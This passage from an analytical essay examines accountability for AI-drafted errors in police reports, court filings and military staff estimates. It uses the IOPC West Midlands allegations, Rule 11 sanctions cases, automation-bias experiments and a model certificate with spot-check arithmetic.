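| Senior officer with a lead role in compiling the report | Gross misconduct | Failed to ensure its accuracy and may have misrepresented some information |
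| Staff member who researched intelligence for the match | Gross misconduct | Took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings |
| Senior officer overseeing the operation | Misconduct | Lacked diligence, and impartiality towards Maccabi's supporters |
| Another senior officer | Misconduct | Oversaw the report inadequately and lacked balance |

These are allegations, and the IOPC will not decide whether anyone has a case to answer until its investigation ends. As of mid-October 2026, it does not appear to have announced any outcome. Guildford has retired, so he cannot be dismissed, but a finding of gross misconduct could still bar him from returning to policing.

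Each allegation concerns the part of the work that the person controlled. The staff member may have to answer for the source and for not disclosing it, the officer who compiled the report for its accuracy, and the chief constable for how closely anyone checked it. If the IOPC upholds all three allegations, it will have found that one person's responsibility does not cancel another's. It has not publicly accused anyone of leaving Copilot accessible to staff who had no permission to use it, or of failing to train them. The advisory group's members are outside the IOPC's remit, though the government is reviewing the guidance for such groups.

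In October 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog, warned police chiefs that where a force's rules on AI are unclear or out of date, staff could commit misconduct without knowing it and even lose their jobs. It asked for training in how to use AI in practice, not just general awareness. This is close to the institutional view, although the IOPC's published allegations in the West Midlands case concern individuals.

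Clear rules may not be enough either. Derbyshire Constabulary authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that nobody entered operational, sensitive or personal data. The IOPC is now investigating a Derbyshire detective for allegedly entering such data and using AI to assess risk and justify decisions. That case is also unproven, but investigators can at least compare the detective's actions with written conditions.

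### How far a police case applies to armies

An error could easily spread through a staff section the way the West Ham match did. One person searches, another compiles and a third approves, and each may assume that an earlier colleague checked the source. Senior officers are not immune, since a chief constable repeated a false account of the search to Parliament. A colonel whose general asks whether a model wrote an estimate could make the same honest mistake.

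The case is a much weaker guide to what to expect of an officer in a hurry. The police had eight days between the first decision and the second meeting, and Guildford described the report as eight or nine pages long, so somebody could have checked every claim in it. Investigators who think the police should have caught the West Ham match need not expect a major to catch a similar error in twenty pages received twenty minutes before a briefing.

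The police also wrote their report after the advisory group had reached its decision, when they had a public position to defend. Staffs normally write estimates before the commander chooses, but they can feel the same pressure to defend a position if everyone knows which route the colonel prefers. A commander can resist this more easily than the advisory group could. The group faced an unusually large number of senior police officers and could only ask them for more evidence, whereas a colonel outranks the staff and can order a captain to produce the original report.

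Discipline would probably look different in an army too. An independent watchdog has published what it suspects each of the five people of doing, whereas an army might handle a similar error through an internal investigation and a reprimand, and publish nothing. A single case also can't show how often such errors occur. This one became known because it went badly wrong, and nobody has counted the police reports in which Copilot was right or a colleague deleted its mistake.

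Secrecy may be the most important difference between the police report and a brigade's estimate. The police report leaked, *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about it, and anyone could look up which teams West Ham had played. Most of the facts in a brigade's estimate are classified, and journalists cannot ask the enemy where its rocket battalions were. If the staff misses an invented fact of that kind, the soldiers who act on it may be the first people able to disprove it.

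## What a staff signature would have to certify

Someone very senior approved the West Midlands police report before it reached the advisory group. The approval showed that the force stood behind the report, but not that anybody had looked up the West Ham match. A major's signature on a fuel estimate has the same weakness. The colonel sees the same signature whether the major spent an hour checking the estimate against the battalions' reports or read only its first paragraph.

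A signature alone does not show whether an officer reviewed a draft thoroughly or only nominally. An officer who reviewed it thoroughly can name the sources, point to what was wrong and admit what he or she had no time to check. To tell the difference, a headquarters could also require a label showing that a language model helped with the draft, a statement of which claims somebody checked against which sources, or an oral test in which the officer defends the estimate without the draft.

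American lawyers are a useful comparison because a federal rule defines what their signatures mean and courts have punished many of them for signing text a model invented.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

*Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers*, one of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, requires at least one lawyer to sign every paper that a represented party files. By signing, the lawyer certifies that the paper has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments have a serious basis, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. The lawyer certifies this only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but must have made a reasonable inquiry first. A lawyer who makes that inquiry and still gets something wrong has not broken the rule.

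The same certification applies to a lawyer who files a paper or later argues from it in court. A staff rule with similar wording would cover a major who briefs an unsigned estimate from the shared folder. The committee that revised Rule 11 in 1983 noted that what counts as a reasonable inquiry may depend on how much time the signer had and whether he relied on another lawyer. A major who had twenty minutes to check an estimate could expect similar allowances.

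A staff signature would have to certify more than good faith. In *Business Guides* (1991), a publisher had accused a competitor of copying ten directory entries, each supposedly containing an error the publisher had planted. A judge's clerk phoned the businesses and found within an hour that nine of the ten entries contained no error. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a sanction against the publisher, which had signed court papers without making such calls. The Court also called a lawyer's duty in signing a "personal, nondelegable responsibility", which is close to what the forwarding view asks of the major.

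The American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory and does not bind courts, but it is more specific than the Army's instruction to verify all outputs. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers who use a model to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. Before submitting anything to a court, however, they must review the model's output and correct false citations, misstatements of fact and omissions of important legal authority. Managers must set clear policies on AI use.

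A staff could divide its checking in a similar way. An intelligence section might test a model on a few hundred drone sightings before letting it sort 25,000, while a logistics officer might check every figure that the choice of route depends on. The duty to look for omissions is harder to apply to staff work. A lawyer can search a legal database for a case the model missed, but a logistics officer may have no comparable way to find out that the southern road floods.

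### Three lawyers and five false citations

The lieutenant, the captain and the major have close counterparts in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. A lawyer drafted two motions for the former head of Alabama's prisons and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, a partner in the firm, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and five were false. The first lawyer corrected the grammar and typing, then signed and filed both motions. The head of their practice group, who had allowed his own name to be used on the motions, had not checked the citations either.

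The lawyer who signed told the judge he understood that by signing he was "verifying and accepting responsibility" for the contents, but that he did not normally check citations his supervisors had added. An army could define what a staff signature certifies just as precisely and still have captains who don't check what a major adds.

A label would not have helped him, because he did not know that the partner had used ChatGPT. If he had filled in a form asking whether AI helped write the motions, he would probably have answered no in good faith.

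The judge, Anna Manasco, publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license them. Two other lawyers' names had appeared on the motions, one by mistake, and she released both because they had taken no part in the work. She also released the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required them to get permission to use it and to check the results fully. That policy protected the firm from punishment but did not keep the false citations out of court. An army with good written rules could likewise be excused while the major is blamed.

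Rule 11 did not apply, because it excludes motions about discovery, the stage when each side obtains evidence from the other. Manasco had to use the court's inherent power instead, which required her to find conduct equivalent to bad faith. An army rule that applied only to signed documents would leave a bigger gap, because nobody has to sign a running estimate.

### Whether the sanctions deter

Manasco chose severe penalties because she thought reprimands and modest fines had failed. Cases have certainly continued to appear. By late December 2025, courts worldwide had written an estimated 712 decisions about invented material, about 90 per cent of them in that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The figure comes from a database that the researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions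 Tracker* (2026), a company's count from the same database, gives these totals for US decisions involving a lawyer:

| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

The monthly rate in 2026 is more than twice the 2025 rate, even though some penalties have become much larger. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court and $109,700 in sanctions and costs against one lawyer in Oregon, both in March 2026.

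We can't conclude from these numbers that sanctions have no effect, because more lawyers are using models, judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases, and a decision may come months after the filing it concerns. Nobody knows how many filings contain model-written text, so nobody can calculate what share of them go wrong. Sanctions may have prevented many more cases, but they have clearly not made checking universal, even though a false citation goes straight to an opponent with good reason to look it up.

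Opposing lawyers don't always check each other's citations. The ABA Journal describes a case in which an appeal court in September 2025 sanctioned a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees. The other side had not alerted the court to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's order. An operations officer who concurs in a fuel estimate could likewise bear some responsibility for not asking an obvious question.

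A false fuel figure is less likely to be caught than a false citation, because no opposing party reads a staff estimate and challenges it, as opposing counsel can with a court filing. If the prospect of exposure doesn't make every lawyer check citations, a threat of punishment printed under a staff signature probably won't make every officer check the figures.

### What experiments show about accountability and signing

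The main experiment on this question is *Accountability and Automation Bias* by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000). In a simulated flight task, students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid alerted them when something needed a response, but it sometimes missed an event or gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

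Different groups of students expected to have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed or their tracking of the target afterwards, while a comparison group had nothing to justify. Students who had to answer for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds than the comparison group, but those who had to answer for speed or tracking did not. A commander who mainly praises a staff for fast estimates may therefore be holding it accountable for the wrong thing.

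*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, suggests how strong the bias can be on this task without such pressure. Students using the aid followed its wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, although they knew the instruments were always accurate. They already underrated the aid, estimating that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. Telling officers to distrust a model may do little if people can follow a machine they distrust.

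Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that holding airline pilots accountable in a simulator made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back through the results. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Staff officers are professionals too, so a new signature block may add little for a major who already takes the work seriously.

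The students in the 2000 experiment expected questions about their work, which is closer to an oral test than to signing a form. The best-known evidence that signing itself changes behaviour has been discredited. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a tax or insurance form rather than the bottom. Governments spent time and money applying the idea.

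Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six experiments with 5,794 people and found no such effect. All five of the original researchers worked on the new paper. One experiment repeated the original tax-form test with 1,235 people, up from 101 in the original. The new paper also identified a problem in the original insurance study, which had measured honesty by the mileage that drivers reported. The two groups' odometers had differed by an average of about 15,000 miles before anyone signed the form. Other researchers later found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021).

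Signing could still be better than not signing, but Kristal and colleagues said they had too little evidence to tell. In *Collective Honesty?*, two of 20 people who signed at the top of a form exaggerated their results, compared with nine of 23 who did not sign. Those groups are very small, and such experiments test whether people lie about their own work for money. A tired major with no wish to cheat may still not open the second battalion's report, and nobody has shown that a signature, at the top or the bottom, would change that.

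### Four ways to vouch for an estimate

The times below are rough guesses for a one-page estimate with nine important claims.

| | What the colonel learns | Time | How an officer can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare signature | Whom to question | Seconds | Sign without reading |
| AI label | That a model had some part in the text | Seconds | Leave it off, or put it on everything |
| Statement of checks | Which claims someone compared with a source, and which nobody did | About 25 minutes | Copy yesterday's statement, or check only the easy claims |
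| Oral test | Whether the officer understands the reasoning | Ten minutes each for the officer and the questioner | Memorise the draft |

If nothing states what a signature certifies, even an honest person can easily sign without considering what they are vouching for. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, writes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing means, and they have a rule they could look up. Staff asked only to sign an estimate would have no such rule.

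The Army already recommends labels, but Florida's courts have moved away from them. Several local courts there had required lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI, each in its own way. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced these requirements with a single one. Anyone who signs a court filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not the filing involved AI. Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) adds that signers who don't comply may face sanctions.

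The Florida wording briefly states what the lawyer has checked. The lawyer has to look up the cases to know that the statement is true, and a judge can test it the same way. It would have covered the Alabama lawyer, who didn't know about ChatGPT but could have searched for the five citations. A staff signature might certify that every figure in the estimate matches the report it came from. That check would have caught the 21,000 gallons, but not a false figure in the report itself.

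A longer statement that names each claim and its source gives the colonel more useful information. It would also help define the role of the named validators that the Fort Polk captains recommended. It takes more work as the estimate gets longer, so it suits short estimates and the few claims that decide a recommendation.

An oral test can reveal things that no form covers. At the Alabama hearing, the lawyer who signed explained in a few sentences that he did not check his supervisors' citations. The head of the practice group had claimed in writing that, in more than ten years, this was the only time he had known the partner to add a citation without validating it. Manasco noticed that the head of the group had not described how he could have known this. The most useful questions for a major are also about how the work was checked, such as "Which report did you open for the second battalion?"

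Questions about reasoning work less well, because a fluent officer can defend a false estimate or mistake a model's arguments for his or her own. The test also takes up a senior officer's time. A colonel who receives thirty products a day can't examine an officer on each, but the executive officer could do it for the one or two estimates behind a major decision.

### A certificate for the fuel estimate

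The certificate below is invented. It uses the same fuel figures as before, but this time a captain checks the nine claims that matter before the major forwards the page.

| Entry | What the officers wrote |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Southern route, if the fuel convoy arrives on the second morning. |
| Drafting | A language model drafted this page at 14:10. |
| Fuel on hand: 39,000 gallons | I compared all three battalions' figures with their 06:00 reports. The draft gave the second battalion 21,000 gallons, but its report gives 12,000. I corrected the figure and redid the comparison by hand. This changed the recommendation from north to south. |
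| Daily use: 20,000 gallons | Matches our fuel log for the past three days. |
| Northern route two days, southern route three | Matches the operations section's movement plan. |
| Convoy: 25,000 gallons, second morning, southern route only | Matches the division's movement table. |
| Not checked | Whether the battalions measured their fuel correctly. Any change since 06:00. The condition of the southern road, because the latest route report is two days old. Whether the model left out anything from the parts of the division's order that do not concern fuel or movement. |
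| What would make the southern route fail | Using more than about 21,300 gallons a day, or receiving less than 21,000 from the convoy. With no convoy, we run out late on the second day. |
| Checked by | Captain, logistics section, 14:30 to 14:55. |
| Forwarded by | Major, S4. I read this page and the three fuel reports. I relied on the captain for the other checks. |

The colonel would do well to start with the items nobody checked. Most of them could matter, but the road stands out because the southern route fails without the convoy, and the convoy needs the road. If it rained last night, the colonel can send an engineer to look at the road before choosing, or ask the division to start the convoy earlier. The colonel might also have the second battalion remeasure its fuel, since the southern route leaves only 4,000 gallons to spare.

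The correction also lets the executive officer ask the other sections to check their estimates. If the model wrote any of them that afternoon from the same reports, the 21,000 figure may be in those too.

If the brigade has no time for any of this, the colonel can still choose the southern route and accept the risk. If the convoy then gets stuck in mud, the general has a record that the S4 disclosed that the road was unchecked and that the colonel went ahead. If the movement table actually said 15,000 gallons, the first person to question is the captain, who wrote that the figure matched. The major has to explain why it was reasonable to rely on the captain. Each officer's statement of what he or she did settles most of the argument about whether the person who prompted, edited or forwarded the draft is its "user".

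Since a false claim to have checked something can be a crime, a nervous captain could put half the claims in the "not checked" row. The colonel can deal with that by sending back any estimate whose recommendation depends on an unchecked claim, unless the captain had a good reason not to check it, such as a deadline.

### When the form becomes routine

People who have worked with checklists will object that nobody will fill in such a form properly for long. After fifty estimates without a serious error, the captain may copy yesterday's certificate, change the times and write "matches" beside every figure. The colonel would then be worse off than with a bare signature, because the page would look carefully checked. A language model could also write the certificate, including the sources, when it drafts the estimate.

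Spot checks are the usual answer, and the Alabama order partly supports them. Manasco wrote that even a spot check by the lawyer who signed would quickly have revealed the problem. But invented citations are unusually easy to catch this way, since the partner had added several at once and nobody could have found one by looking it up. A spot check of the figures on a certificate could miss that the certificate was entirely made up, because the figures can all be right.

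Suppose that 3 per cent of a model's claims are wrong, as in the earlier illustration, and the captain has stopped opening the reports. An executive officer who checks two of the nine claims against their sources will find an error only about 6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.97²). In the other 94 per cent or so of cases, the checks the captain invented will look sound.

Planting errors works better. If the executive officer changes one of the nine figures in one draft in ten, on average, before the captain sees it, a captain who never opens the reports has about an 88 per cent chance of missing at least one planted error over twenty estimates (1 − 0.9²⁰). A conscientious captain who catches 70 per cent of the errors would also miss at least one about 46 per cent of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰), so a single miss should prompt questions rather than punishment.

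The executive officer can ask the captain what else was in the second battalion's report, such as who sent it or how many vehicles it listed as broken down. A captain who read it an hour ago will probably remember something. If the computer system records who opened each file and when, the executive officer can compare that record with the times on the certificate. Each check takes a few minutes, and a brigade that can't spare that time for one estimate in ten probably shouldn't rely on the certificates.
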